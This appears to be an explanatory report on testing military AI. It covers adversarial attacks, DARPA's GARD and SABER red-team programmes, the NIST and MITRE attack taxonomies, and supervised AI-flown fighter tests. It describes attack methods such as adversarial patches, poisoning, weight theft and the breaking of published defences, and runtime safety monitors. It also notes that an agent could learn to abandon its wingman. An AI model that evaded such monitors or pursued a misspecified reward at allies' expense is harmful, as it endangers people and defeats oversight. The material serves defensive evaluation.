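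Model theft means copying a model, either by taking its weights or by collecting many of its outputs and training an imitation on them. In a war, the enemy may recover a crashed drone with the model on board. The theft does not itself cause a failure, but it lets the attacker practise on the copy in private, with as many attempts as they like.

### GARD

In 2019, DARPA launched Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) to build better defences. DARPA said existing defences protected only against attacks that their designers had defined in advance. A network trained to ignore one kind of sticker might remain just as vulnerable to another.

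The GARD programme's most lasting products were tools for testing defences. DARPA (2021) released Armory, a testbed that runs a defended model against known attacks in realistic scenarios and lets researchers check whether the result holds when the scenario changes. Armory draws many of its attacks from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library that predates the programme. The programme also released APRICOT, a set of images for studying printed patches that fool object detectors. MITRE built these resources with IBM, Google Research, Two Six Technologies and the University of Chicago.

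Scoring a defence takes at least two figures, the model's accuracy on clean inputs and its accuracy under attack, because many defences lower the first to raise the second. Suppose a defence lowers accuracy on clean pictures from 95% to 88% but raises accuracy on attacked pictures from 5% to 60%. It gives more right answers overall only if more than about 11% of the pictures are attacked. Even if fewer are attacked, an official might want the defence if the attacks would come at the worst moments. This is one reason to test in scenarios. DARPA's *GARD* criticised earlier evaluations for using simple measures that might have little to do with security.

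The 60% is also only an upper limit on how well the defended model would do against a real opponent, since a better attack could lower it. Researchers have repeatedly published high scores for new defences, and others have then found better attacks. Randomised smoothing, which adds noise to each picture many times, provides a lower limit, but only for small changes to the picture.

In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner re-examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had just accepted. Seven of them worked largely by hiding the information that standard attacks use to decide how to change each pixel. Images that fooled the model still existed, but the standard attacks could no longer find them. Using attacks adapted to each defence, the researchers broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. Two years later, Florian Tramèr and colleagues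 broke all 13 of the defences they selected, even though the designers had tried to adapt attacks to their own defences before publishing. Tramèr's group chose the 13 as instructive examples, so other defences might hold up, but the results do show that designers are poor judges of their own defences.

The pattern has continued with language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), which Carlini and Tramèr also worked on, defeated 12 recent defences, most of them more than 90% of the time. Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero. Human attackers can also find weaknesses that the original tests missed, and NIST's testing centre has helped to analyse a public contest in which people tried to hijack AI agents.

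DARPA's GARD programme tried to teach researchers to find flaws in defences against attack. Google Research contributed a collection of deliberately broken defences for them to practise on, each representing a common idea. Bruce Draper, who managed the programme, likened this openness to that of cryptography, where designers publish their methods and invite others to attack them. The comparison suits academic research, but a military programme may not want to publish the model its vehicles depend on.

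By March 2024, GARD had passed some of its tools to the Pentagon's AI office, and the programme was due to end that year. The Pentagon had requested $10 million for it for fiscal year 2024 and nothing for 2025. Turek described the programme's defences as state of the art, but this only compares them with other defences and doesn't show how many attacks would still succeed. In the same budget documents, the Pentagon called the techniques then in use for defending AI brittle, and attributed this to weak testing and a focus on individual attacks.

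### SABER

DARPA's next programme in this field pays people to attack military AI systems and leaves defending them to others. DARPA published the call for proposals, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), in March 2025. Researchers had demonstrated many attacks in laboratories, usually with full access to the model's weights and complete control over its input. Nobody had shown how well the attacks work on a military system in the field. DARPA therefore treated the published results as an upper bound on the damage and left open whether real attacks would reach it.

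Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign, and a network read it as a 45 mph speed limit sign in every laboratory picture and in about 85% of video frames from a moving car. But the researchers had cropped the frames to show the sign, whereas a real vehicle must first find it in the full image. An adversarial patch in a field also has to work in glare and rain, and from any angle at which the sensor approaches.

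Laboratory results could also understate the danger. Army lieutenant colonel Nathaniel Bastian, who manages SABER, said in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that people had focused too much on the model. An enemy might also attack the sensors, the data links or the database used for retraining, or several of these at once. For example, a cyberattack could steal the model's weights, helping the enemy design a more effective patch.

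SABER is building a red team, a group that attacks a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. Contractors supply the attack techniques, and one of them combines these into a common toolkit. A government team plans the exercises and carries out the attacks. Other developers lend the vehicles, which the military could deploy within one to three years. The programme excludes generative models and attacks that bypass the AI, such as hacking a vehicle's steering directly. Attackers may hack the camera feed to mislead the steering.

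| | Ground vehicle exercise | Drone exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Likely sensors | Colour and thermal cameras, GPS, lidar, radar | Colour camera, probably a thermal camera |
| Red team's aim | Reduce the vehicle's average speed | Make reconnaissance or strike missions fail |
| Movement | Fairly predictable paths | Approach from any direction |
| Planned site | Seattle area | West Point, New York |
| Planned timing | Months 5 to 13 | Months 14 to 22 |

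The ground vehicle's sensors make it harder to deceive, because a printed pattern that hides a boulder from its colour camera does not affect its lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. But the vehicle has to follow the ground, so attackers can guess where it will pass and put the pattern there. A drone has fewer sensors to fool, although attackers cannot be sure which side of the object it will see.

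The red team's access will vary as well. The call promised no passwords, model weights or hidden ways into the system before an attack. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) added that the exercises would compare four levels of access. White-box attackers can see the whole model, gray-box attackers can see part of it, and black-box attackers can only submit inputs and observe the outputs. DARPA does not define the fourth level, "hidden-box", but it seems to mean that attackers cannot even do that. The comparison should help the Army judge how much protection it gains from keeping the weights secret, which would be a lot if attacks work only with white-box access and little if they work nearly as well without it.

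DARPA scores the red team with a formula:

R = 1/(θₚP + θₜT + θ꜀C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of the attack, scaled to between 0 and 1, and the three θ values are weights that add up to 1. A high R means the attack does a lot of damage quickly and cheaply.

Suppose the ground vehicle normally averages 20 km/h and an attack slows it to 16, so that P is 0.8. If T is 0.6, C is 0.4 and the weights are equal, R is about 1.67. DARPA wants R to rise by 40% between the first and last experiments of each exercise. The red team could achieve this by slowing the vehicle to about 6 km/h with the same time and cost, or by keeping the speed at 16 km/h and cutting the time and cost by about half. A commander would view these outcomes very differently, so the score is of little use without the three figures behind it. DARPA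 seems to agree, since it intends the formula to show a range of trade-offs rather than a single best attack.

The first experiment in each exercise uses only existing tools, which gives a sensible baseline for judging whether the new tools help. Practice could also improve the score, because by the fourth experiment the government team will have spent eight months learning how the vehicle behaves.

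DARPA had planned to start work in November 2025. BAE Systems received a $3.9 million contract in February 2026, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). In May, Kitware (2026) announced a $4 million contract to develop physical attacks. If DARPA counted its 24 months from February, the ground vehicle exercise was due to run from June 2026 to February 2027. One bidder assumed that the vehicle would come from RACER, a DARPA programme for fast off-road driving, and DARPA did not correct this. RACER had finished its final tests by January 2026 and was ready to pass to military units, according to Defence Blog's *DARPA completes RACER autonomous vehicle testing*.

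No results from the SABER exercises seem to be public. Their absence is weak evidence about how the vehicles performed, because all attendees need security clearances and DARPA must approve any publication. There is also no public sign that another office has taken over the red team or its toolkit. DARPA's intended users include US Cyber Command and the Pentagon's operational test office, which now has 46 staff for its existing work.

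Bastian (2025) noted in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* that no Pentagon organisation had proper guidelines for certifying AI red teams, and that there was no suitable test ground. For conventional cybersecurity, the Pentagon has an established sequence of tests that ends with a simulated enemy attack. The equivalent for AI had barely got past working out its requirements.

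### How NIST and MITRE describe attacks

Results from different red teams are hard to compare if each team uses its own terms for what it did. NIST and MITRE have each published a vocabulary, and the two serve different purposes.

NIST AI 100-2, revised in March 2025, classifies attacks on AI systems. It separates attacks on predictive AI, such as image classifiers, from attacks on generative AI. It then sorts them by stage (during training or after deployment), by the attacker's goal, and by how much the attacker knows and can control. It lists three goals for attacks on predictive AI: making the system generally unusable (an "availability breakdown"), causing particular wrong outputs (an "integrity violation"), and extracting private information about the model or its data (a "privacy compromise").

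MITRE describes ATLAS as a knowledge base of adversaries' tactics and techniques. A tactic is the attacker's goal at one step, and a technique is a way of achieving it. ATLAS draws on real attacks and on realistic demonstrations by red teams, and follows the format of ATT&CK, MITRE's widely used catalogue of ordinary cyberattacks.

Suppose an enemy wants to move trucks past a surveillance drone. It learns roughly what kind of detector the drone uses, practises on a similar model and paints the trucks with a pattern that the detector ignores. In NIST's terms, the whole operation is an evasion attack on a predictive system after deployment. The goal is an integrity violation, and the attacker has gray-box knowledge and controls part of what the camera sees. An analyst using ATLAS would record it as a sequence:

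| What the enemy does | ATLAS tactic |
|---|---|
| Reads public material about the drone and its software | Reconnaissance |
| Builds a stand-in for the detector and designs the pattern | AI Attack Staging |
| Drives the painted trucks where the drone will see them | AI Model Access, through the physical environment |
| Escapes detection, so the drone reports an empty road | Impact |

The NIST description would help a researcher find comparable experiments and defences. The ATLAS sequence is more useful to the unit that operates the drone, because each row is a step the unit could interrupt, for example by publishing less about the software or sending a second drone with a different sensor. CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS* points out that AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging are the two tactics with no counterpart in the older ATT&CK catalogue, so an analyst who used only ATT&CK would have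 nowhere to record the middle of this attack.

ATLAS has grown quickly. In September 2025 it had 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies, according to MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025). The May 2026 release had 16 tactics and about 170 techniques, counting sub-techniques. EC-Council, a cybersecurity training organisation, gives the same totals and also lists 57 case studies and 35 mitigations. MITRE now updates the catalogue every month, so the current figures are probably higher.

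The number of techniques in ATLAS is a poor measure of danger, because some have worked only in research. In 2025 MITRE began labelling each technique as feasible (shown in research), demonstrated (shown by a red team on a realistic system) or realised (used in a real attack). If MITRE ever adds SABER's results to ATLAS, some physical attacks could move from feasible to demonstrated.

MITRE also collects incident reports through its AI Incident Sharing initiative, which it launched with more than 15 companies in October 2024. An organisation that submits an incident can join the group that receives anonymised data about other incidents, according to IT Brew (2024). The reports cover the affected system, the attacker and how the attack was detected, in a format that existing security software can read. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2024), the part of MITRE that runs the scheme, compared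 it with CVE, MITRE's public list of software vulnerabilities.

In May 2026, Cunningham and Dotter announced a first "rapid response" report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, to get advice to defenders sooner after a major incident. They thanked 16 companies for helping to expand ATLAS. Most are banks, technology firms or security companies, and only Booz Allen Hamilton does most of its business with the US government. The ATLAS catalogue therefore probably covers chatbots and business software better than drones. It also cannot give the probability of an attack, because companies choose whether to report and nobody counts the systems that enemies left alone or attacked unnoticed.

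### What a red team can establish

A successful attack is much stronger evidence that a system is vulnerable than a failed attack is that it is secure. If the red team stops the ground vehicle with a printed sheet, the weakness exists, however many miles the vehicle has driven without failure. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made the same point about ordinary software in 1969, observing that testing can show the presence of bugs but not their absence.

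The 3/n rule can't bound the risk of deliberate attack, because it applies only to further attempts drawn at random from the same source as the tests. If 30 red-team attempts all fail, the rule gives a 10% upper bound on the success rate of such attempts, but an enemy will not choose its attacks from the red team's list. The enemy also needs only one attack that works, which it can then use against every vehicle with the same model.

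Two red teams can roughly estimate how many weaknesses remain undiscovered. If they work separately on the same vehicle and find 20 and 15 weaknesses, with ten in common, the second team has found half of what the first team found. It may therefore have found about half of all the weaknesses, which would put the total at about 30. The teams have found 25 between them, so about five would remain. Biologists similarly estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. The estimate assumes that the teams search independently and that all weaknesses are equally easy to find. SABER is supposed to produce a shared toolkit, and teams that use the same toolkit would tend to find the same weaknesses, which would make the estimate too low.

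Retraining the model to resist the red team's printed sheet may fix the general weakness, or it may only teach the model to recognise that sheet. Until a new red team has tried to fool the retrained model, the 13 defences that Tramèr's group broke are a reason to suspect that it has only learned to recognise the sheet.

For these reasons, a red team is unsuitable for proving that a system is secure, but officials rarely need proof. They have to decide which vehicle to field and what precautions to take, and measuring the attacker's effort can help with both. American safes already carry ratings based on such measurements. Testers attack them with a listed set of tools, and a safe rated TL-30 has resisted for 30 minutes of working time. It can still be opened eventually, but a bank can use the rating to compare it with a cheaper safe and arrange for a guard to pass every 20 minutes.

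SABER's time and cost figures could serve the same purpose. If one person with a printer can defeat one vehicle in an afternoon, but defeating another takes a skilled team three weeks and an expensive transmitter, the Army has good reason to prefer the second vehicle. Bastian proposed using the inverse of the red team's score, 1/R, as a proxy for security risk, with lower values meaning greater risk.

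The comparison with safes has limits. A burglar who has opened one safe must do nearly the same work on the next, but much of the work in attacking a learned component goes into designing the attack, and reusing it against the rest of the fleet may take almost no effort. Attacks also get easier as tools improve, so a rating from 2026 could be badly out of date by 2028. A hostile state can also spend far more than the few million dollars in each known SABER contract. The measured effort is best read as the most that an opponent of similar skill would need, since a cleverer one might find an easier way in.

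## What have flights of AI-controlled fighter aircraft shown?

Since December 2022, DARPA and the Air Force have let learned controllers fly full-size fighter jets, beginning with the Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme. These flights provide the most complete public record of a learned component controlling a military machine that could kill its crew. They are good evidence that the Air Force can test such a component safely in the air, but weak evidence that it could fly safely without supervision.

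### From simulated dogfights to real ones

A dogfight is a close fight between aircraft whose pilots can see each other. DARPA started with dogfights because pilots have to master basic manoeuvres before more complicated missions, according to *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021). In those trials, held in 2020, eight finalists entered programs that flew simulated aircraft one against one. Some programs followed written rules, and others relied entirely on machine learning. The entry described in the paper had several learned policies, each specialised for one aspect of a fight, and switched between them as the fight developed.

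The AI won all five of its simulated fights against human pilots, according to Defense News (2024). But its developers had not yet trained it to follow safety rules, including limits that protect the jet from structural damage. Being free to exceed those limits gave it an unfair advantage, so the score is a poor guide to real combat.

For the real flights, the Air Force used the X-62A VISTA, a two-seat F-16 whose computers can make it handle like other aircraft. AI agents, the learned programs that issue the flying commands, flew it 12 times between 1 and 16 December 2022. Edwards Air Force Base's *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet* explains that ACE's agents fought simulated opponents at close range, while agents from a separate Air Force programme fought one beyond visual range. The AI was in control for more than 17 hours, according to Mönch's *First Engagement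 of AI on a Tactical Aircraft*.

More flights followed in April 2023. For two weeks in September 2023, AI agents flew against an F-16 with a human pilot. They started with defensive manoeuvres, went on to attack, and finished with nose-to-nose passes in which the jets came within 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour. ACE made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024), but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* places all 21 flights before the dogfights.

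Engineers reprogrammed the agents almost daily, according to TWZ's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*. They changed more than 100,000 lines of software that the Air Force classes as flight-critical, or nearly 5,000 lines per flight. Two pilots sat in the cockpit to monitor the aircraft and switch between agents, and they never had to take over. The team reported no violations of the training rules, which set out the Air Force's norms for safe and ethical flying.

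Officials will not disclose how often the AI beat the human pilot. Frank Kendall, then secretary of the Air Force, said in December 2023 that the AI "wins routinely with the way they structured the test", apparently referring to this work. In May 2024 Kendall flew in the X-62A while its agents manoeuvred against a simulated threat. Hatch and Kozaitis report in *AF Secretary Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards* that neither he nor the safety pilot touched the controls.

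### How the Air Force approved the flights

Test pilot Gregory Search (2025) describes in *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* how each team first ran its agent in a purely software simulation, then in one that included hardware. The developers also added the aircraft's structural limits, which the earlier simulations had left out. Colonel James Valpiani, who commanded the Air Force Test Pilot School at the time, said an agent moved to live flight only once simulations showed it was routinely safe.

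In the air, a runtime monitor checked the aircraft against more than 200 limits. If the aircraft approached one, a "safety trip" disconnected the experimental controller, stabilised the aircraft and gave control to the safety pilot. The system dates from the late 1990s, and the Air Force did not change it when it upgraded the aircraft for AI, according to The Air Current. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, called the agents "completely unproven robots" but said every test was "low risk", meaning no riskier than normal flying in an F-16.

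Both descriptions can be true because the approval depended much more on the trips and the pilot than on the agent. This also let engineers change so much software so quickly. Under DO-178C, they would have had to trace changes in flight-critical code back to requirements and test them again. On the X-62A, they could update an agent using data from one flight and fly the new version within hours, "without encountering airworthiness or safety issues", as one official put it. In later missile-evasion tests on the same aircraft, Lockheed Martin also tested updates in hours before loading them onto the jet, according to The Aviationist (2026).

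The safety pilot was probably least useful during the closest passes. At 1,200 miles per hour an aircraft covers 2,000 feet in just over a second, which leaves almost no time to notice and correct a mistake. The team therefore had to rely on the gradual build-up, the agents' training in collision avoidance and the automatic limits.

The Air Force does not seem to have published how often the trips disconnected an agent. Twenty-one flights without a disconnection would be some evidence that the agents were safe, while dozens of disconnections and no accident would mostly be evidence that the trips work.

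A safety trip is abrupt, which makes it awkward for an aircraft that has to fight close to its limits. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a gentler monitor on the X-62A in September 2024. Their software keeps calculating whether a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, would still keep the aircraft within its limits. It then blends two commands:

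command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

The value of λ is close to 0 when the aircraft is well inside its limits and rises to 1 as it reaches them. Suppose the pilot tries to roll left at 40 degrees per second and the backup commands a roll to the right at 20. The aircraft then rolls left at 25 degrees per second if λ is 0.25, and right at 5 if λ is 0.75.

Over five flights and 14 test scenarios, a human pilot tried to break the limits. The aircraft stayed inside its altitude and airspace boundaries but exceeded its g-force limit by fractions of a g. The software's safety guarantee holds for a simplified model of the aircraft, and the real jet's response to commands was more complicated. A slightly larger margin would probably prevent the g-force violations. Some tests also produced rapid losses of speed, which no rule in the software covered. Because the pilot was human,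 the tests didn't show how the monitor would perform with an AI agent that had learned to fly right up against the limits.

In April 2026 the Test Pilot School evaluated another set of safety rules, meant to keep autonomous aircraft within limits their users set. It also installed an outside developer's agent on the X-62A, according to Kohler in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*.

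### What the approval did not cover

The Air Force cleared the agents for supervised test flights but did not certify any of them for operational use. In a programme video released in April 2024, Valpiani said there was no civil or military pathway "to certify machine learning agents for flight critical systems". The Pentagon said the team had devised its methods "in advance of formal verification methods for AI-based autonomy". The test procedures in Manual 5000.101 also do not cover reinforcement learning, which ACE used to train its agents.

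The Air Force wants this technology for its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that will fly alongside crewed fighters. It expects to field more than a thousand of them over the next decade. They could keep only some of the X-62A's safeguards:

| Safeguard on the X-62A | Could an uncrewed combat aircraft have it? |
|---|---|
| Simulation before flight | Yes |
| Automatic limits on height, load and position | Yes, but a limit that is safe in training might stop the aircraft from dodging a missile |
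| A pilot on board who can take over | No, and an enemy may jam a remote operator's radio link |
| A known opponent who follows training rules | Only in training |

The pilot is the hardest safeguard to replace, because the safety trips hand control to a person. Kendall has also argued that people can supervise AI in air combat, but that a person who tries to intervene will lose because the AI reacts much faster. If he is right, having a person take control, the safeguard that made the test flights acceptable, would be a handicap in war.

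### VENOM and AIR

The X-62A is one of a kind, so the Air Force and DARPA have modified ordinary F-16s for the next stage, under a programme called the Viper Experimentation and Next-generation Operations Model (VENOM). On 16 July 2026, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was controlling one of these jets in flight tests at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. A pilot stays on board to supervise and can move between human and AI control with a switch. D'Urso (2026) reports in *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification* that the flights began about two years after work on the jets started.

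The modification connects the agent to the flight controls and sensors without changing the aircraft's core software. This should make approval easier, since engineers can keep the existing evidence for that software and focus on the new connection. VENOM should also produce flight data faster, because the Air Force planned to convert six jets. DARPA has not said how many flights or hours the agent has completed, or whether the pilot ever had to intervene.

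The VENOM jets will serve DARPA's Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR) programme, which aims to develop agents for combat beyond visual range with several aircraft on each side. Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* reports that AI systems now routinely fly mock dogfights at close range. But Valpiani, who managed AIR until July 2026, said of the next step that "many hard questions remain concerning the performance and trustworthiness of combat AI".

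### Combat beyond visual range

ACE's agents did not have to find their opponent with sensors, because the system gave them the other aircraft's data directly. This was a large advantage that they would not have against a real enemy. *Search* estimates that this data comprises fewer than 100 parameters, whereas real sensors can produce megabits of data every second. ACE therefore tested whether a learned component can fly and fight when it is given the other aircraft's location. In this respect its agents were more like the ACAS Xu networks, which receive distances and speeds, than like TaxiNet, which has to interpret a picture.

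At long range, an agent has to work out where the enemy is from incomplete and sometimes false information. Search lists some of the problems. Radar warning receivers can report threats that do not exist, radar can give ambiguous readings of a target's distance and speed, and infrared cameras can lose an aircraft that does not stand out against the sky. If the enemy jams GPS, the backup navigation system's estimate of the aircraft's position may drift by 0.8 nautical miles (about 1.5 kilometres) an hour or more.

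*AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the Test Pilot School tested an AI agent with a real sensor in April 2026. An infrared sensor on the X-62A tracked a T-38 jet and passed the data to the agent, which completed 27 intercepts over eight flights. If no attempts failed and each intercept was independent, the 3/n rule puts the probability of failure at no more than about 11%. That is a respectable result for a first trial, but it covers only one sensor and one type of target, and the T-38 was presumably not trying to jam or deceive the X-62A.

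Simulations of long-range combat are also harder to check. *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (2026) explains that the more closely the simulated aircraft, sensors and weapons match the real ones, the more of an agent's training carries over to flight. A dogfight simulation mainly has to reproduce how an F-16 flies, which engineers can measure on their own aircraft. Beyond visual range, the outcome depends much more on the enemy's radar, missiles and jamming, which American testers usually have to estimate. Software updates also keep changing how well the testers' own sensors detect targets, so Search argues that trying to reproduce detection performance exactly is "a losing strategy".

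According to the 2026 simulation paper, work on larger formations of aircraft still rewards each agent individually, so the reward contains no information about the agent's ally. An agent trained this way could learn to survive by leaving its wingman exposed.

### About 30 hours of flight

The December 2022 flights averaged about 1.4 hours of AI control each. If the other flights were similar, the AI flew for about 30 hours over ACE's 21 flights. By the 3/n rule, 30 hours without a failure show only that the failure rate is at most one failure in ten hours. Showing that the agents met the civil requirement of one failure in a billion hours would take 100 million times as much flying.

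An uncrewed combat aircraft doesn't need to meet the civil figure, since nobody is on board and the Air Force may accept losing some. But it will fly close to crewed aircraft. Suppose 1,000 uncrewed aircraft each fly 200 hours a year, and the Air Force tolerates one collision with a crewed aircraft a year across the fleet. The collision rate must then be no more than one per 200,000 flight hours, and showing this would take 600,000 hours without a collision. Six VENOM jets, each flying 200 hours a year, would need 500 years to fly that many hours.

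Engineers kept changing the agents during the 30 hours, so those hours are not really one test. If one version flew for two hours before its next update, that version's record rules out almost no faults. The Air Force could freeze one version, but it would lose the rapid improvement that made the X-62A so useful for research.

A comparison with human pilots doesn't help much either. Valpiani called dogfighting inherently very dangerous and cited dozens of mid-air collisions among F-16s and F/A-18s over the past few decades. But those aircraft flew so many training flights in that time that a typical human pilot would also be very likely to complete 21 flights without a collision, as would an AI that was many times more dangerous.

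### What simulation adds

Simulation is the only practical way to get many more test hours. ACE's agents learned through "billions" of simulated runs, according to the programme manager, Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron. If each run lasted two minutes, a billion would total 33 million hours. These cannot count as test hours, because the agents were still learning and made many of their mistakes in those runs. But developers could stop training an agent and then test it in as many new simulated fights as their computing power allowed.

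The result would be the agent's failure rate in the simulator. Suppose the agent fails there once in a million hours, but the simulator leaves out a kind of icing or sensor fault that occurs once in every 1,000 hours of real flight. If the agent crashes in half of those cases, its real failure rate is about one in 2,000 hours, which is 500 times the simulated rate, and more simulated hours would not reveal the difference.

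Live flights can reveal some of these gaps. Engineers can compare the aircraft's response with the simulator's prediction throughout a flight, so a few hours can expose an error in the flight model, such as the one that let the X-62A exceed its g limit. An official from the Air Force's long-range combat programme gave this as the reason for flying the agents, calling it critical "to validate the difference from the simulator to live flights". A few hours are much less likely to expose an error that matters only in rare conditions. Peacetime flights also cannot fully check the simulator's model of an enemy, however many hours the VENOM jets fly.

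## How does NIST measure the reliability of an AI system?

It is unclear how much can be inferred about later use from a short test record, such as the Air Force's 30 hours of AI-controlled flight, or from a chatbot's good benchmark score. NIST publishes methods that developers, buyers and testers can use to measure reliability themselves. It does not rate AI systems or set a failure rate for them to meet. Much of its recent work deals with language models, and several of the main documents are still drafts.

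| Document | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 | How an organisation handles the risks of AI | Final, 2023; draft successor, December 2026 |
| AI 800-2 | Running automated benchmark tests | Draft, January 2026 |
| AI 800-3 | Statistical analysis of test results | Final, February 2026 |
| AI 800-4 | Monitoring after deployment | Published March 2026 |
| "Zero draft" testing standard | Testing, evaluation, verification and validation | Outline, with full text still to come in March 2026 |
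| AI 200-2 | Designing a set of tests for one system | Draft, August 2026 |

### The AI Risk Management Framework

In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2021, Congress directed NIST to write a voluntary framework for managing the risks of AI. NIST published version 1.0 in January 2023. The framework divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage.

Suppose the Army applied the framework to the language model that answers its mechanics' repair questions. Under "govern", it would decide who is responsible for the model, how much risk is acceptable and who can withdraw it. Under "map", it would write down who will use the model, on which vehicles and in what conditions, and what harm a wrong answer could do. Under "measure", it would choose metrics, test the model and record how far the results apply outside the test conditions. Under "manage", it would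 act on the results, for example by having a second mechanic check any advice about brakes, and keep monitoring the model in service.

The framework treats validity and reliability as the basis for other qualities such as safety and security. It defines reliability as performing as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. Like the presidential memorandum of June 2026, it includes no number in the definition.

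An organisation that follows the "measure" function has to show that the remaining safety risk is within its tolerance, but it sets that tolerance itself. One contractor could accept one dangerous answer in 1,000 and another only one in 100,000, and both could fully follow the framework.

An error rate of 1% might be fine for looking up part numbers but terrible for identifying targets. In an older draft on AI measurement, NIST doubted that anyone could develop a single meaningful metric for all of AI, and accepted that it could not deal with every application individually.

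NIST is not a regulator, so it cannot punish anyone for ignoring the framework. The law firm Akin Gump noted that no law required organisations to adopt version 1.0, but expected it to help in judging whether they had acted reasonably. A company worried about lawsuits might follow it for that reason. This incentive is probably weaker for weapons, because American law often protects the military from such suits, along with contractors that followed its specifications.

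On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) announced a draft successor, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, and asked for public comments. The new name follows President Trump's September order on terminology. The announcement's diagram still shows the same four functions, so the basic structure seems unchanged. The White House's AI Action Plan had also called for a revision to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, as NIST noted in March.

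Those deletions don't have to change how anyone measures reliability. But a camera system that misses dark-skinned people more often than others has a problem with reliability as well as fairness, and testers will find it only if they calculate results for each group separately.

### AI 800-2 on automated benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a method for marking the answers. In an automated benchmark, software puts the questions to the model and marks the answers, so the test is easy to repeat. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced the draft of AI 800-2 on 30 January 2026. CAISI wrote the draft, drawing partly on its own tests of frontier models. Comments closed on 31 March, and no final version seems to have appeared.

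The draft divides a benchmark test into three stages. First, evaluators define what they want to find out and choose benchmarks that measure it. They then design the procedure, run it and look for bugs. Finally, they analyse the results statistically, share the details and limit their claims to what the test supports. An evaluator who followed the draft would report the benchmark, the settings, the number of attempts at each question and the uncertainty in the score, rather than just saying that a model "can diagnose electrical faults".

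The most detailed public criticism is Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). It mainly criticises the draft for concentrating on capability, meaning what a model can do, and treating reliability mostly as an optional extra. An agent that completes 70% of its tasks gets the same ordinary accuracy score whether it fails on the same 30% every time or fails unpredictably on different tasks in each run.

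Suppose two agents each score 80% on 100 tasks. The first always completes the same 80 tasks and fails the other 20. The second has an 80% chance of completing any task each time it tries. If testers run every task five times, the first agent completes 80 tasks all five times, while the second does so for only about 33, since 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33. The Army could bar the first agent from the 20 tasks it fails, but this wouldn't work for the second because it could fail any task.

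The Princeton University researchers tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs. They measured whether an agent behaves the same way each time, copes with changed conditions and can tell when it is likely to fail, and how bad its failures are. Agents often coped with technical faults such as a connection timing out, but failed when someone reworded an instruction. Between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only slightly. The researchers call these findings preliminary, and the models are now at least a year old, so the gap may have narrowed. The study is still good evidence that accuracy and reliability can improve at different speeds.

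They asked NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement, whereas the draft treats the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They also wanted evaluators to reword prompts systematically and report the worst outcomes alongside the average. The draft does mention measuring worst-case behaviour, as an emerging practice for high-stakes decisions.

Other commenters wanted a wider scope. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) asked NIST to cover tests done for certification, because insurers, regulators and credentialing organisations increasingly rely on evaluation results. This request matters most for military use. A developer can use a rough score to compare two versions of a model, but an official who has to approve one of them needs to know what score is good enough. AI 800-2 does not give that figure. In the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment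 Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), a group of civil rights organisations also welcomed the draft and hoped that NIST would expand it.

Even as a draft, AI 800-2 has had some influence abroad. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, refers evaluators to it for advice on testing agents. NIST had said it expected to write guidelines for other kinds of evaluation, and in November it opened one of these for comment, a draft on evaluating "uplift", the extra ability people gain from using a model (*Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026).

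### AI 800-3 and the two kinds of accuracy

If a model answers 400 of 500 benchmark questions correctly, its score is 80%. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, says this score can be used to assess either benchmark accuracy, which is how well the model does on those 500 questions, or generalised accuracy, which is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. A buyer nearly always wants to know the generalised accuracy, because mechanics will also ask questions that are not in the test.

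For generalised accuracy, testers treat the 500 questions as a random sample from the population. If the model answers each question once, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) = 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2/500) ≈ 0.035

or 3.5 percentage points. The test therefore supports a claim that the model would answer between 76.5% and 83.5% of similar questions correctly. Hoeffding's inequality would give a wider margin of 6.1 points for the same test, because it does not use the measured accuracy.

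Testers might hope to shrink the margin by asking the same questions again. This works only in part. The uncertainty has two sources: the model may answer one question differently on different runs, and some questions are harder than others, so a different 500 would have given a different score. If the model answers each question k times, the margin becomes

1.96 × √((B + W/k)/n)

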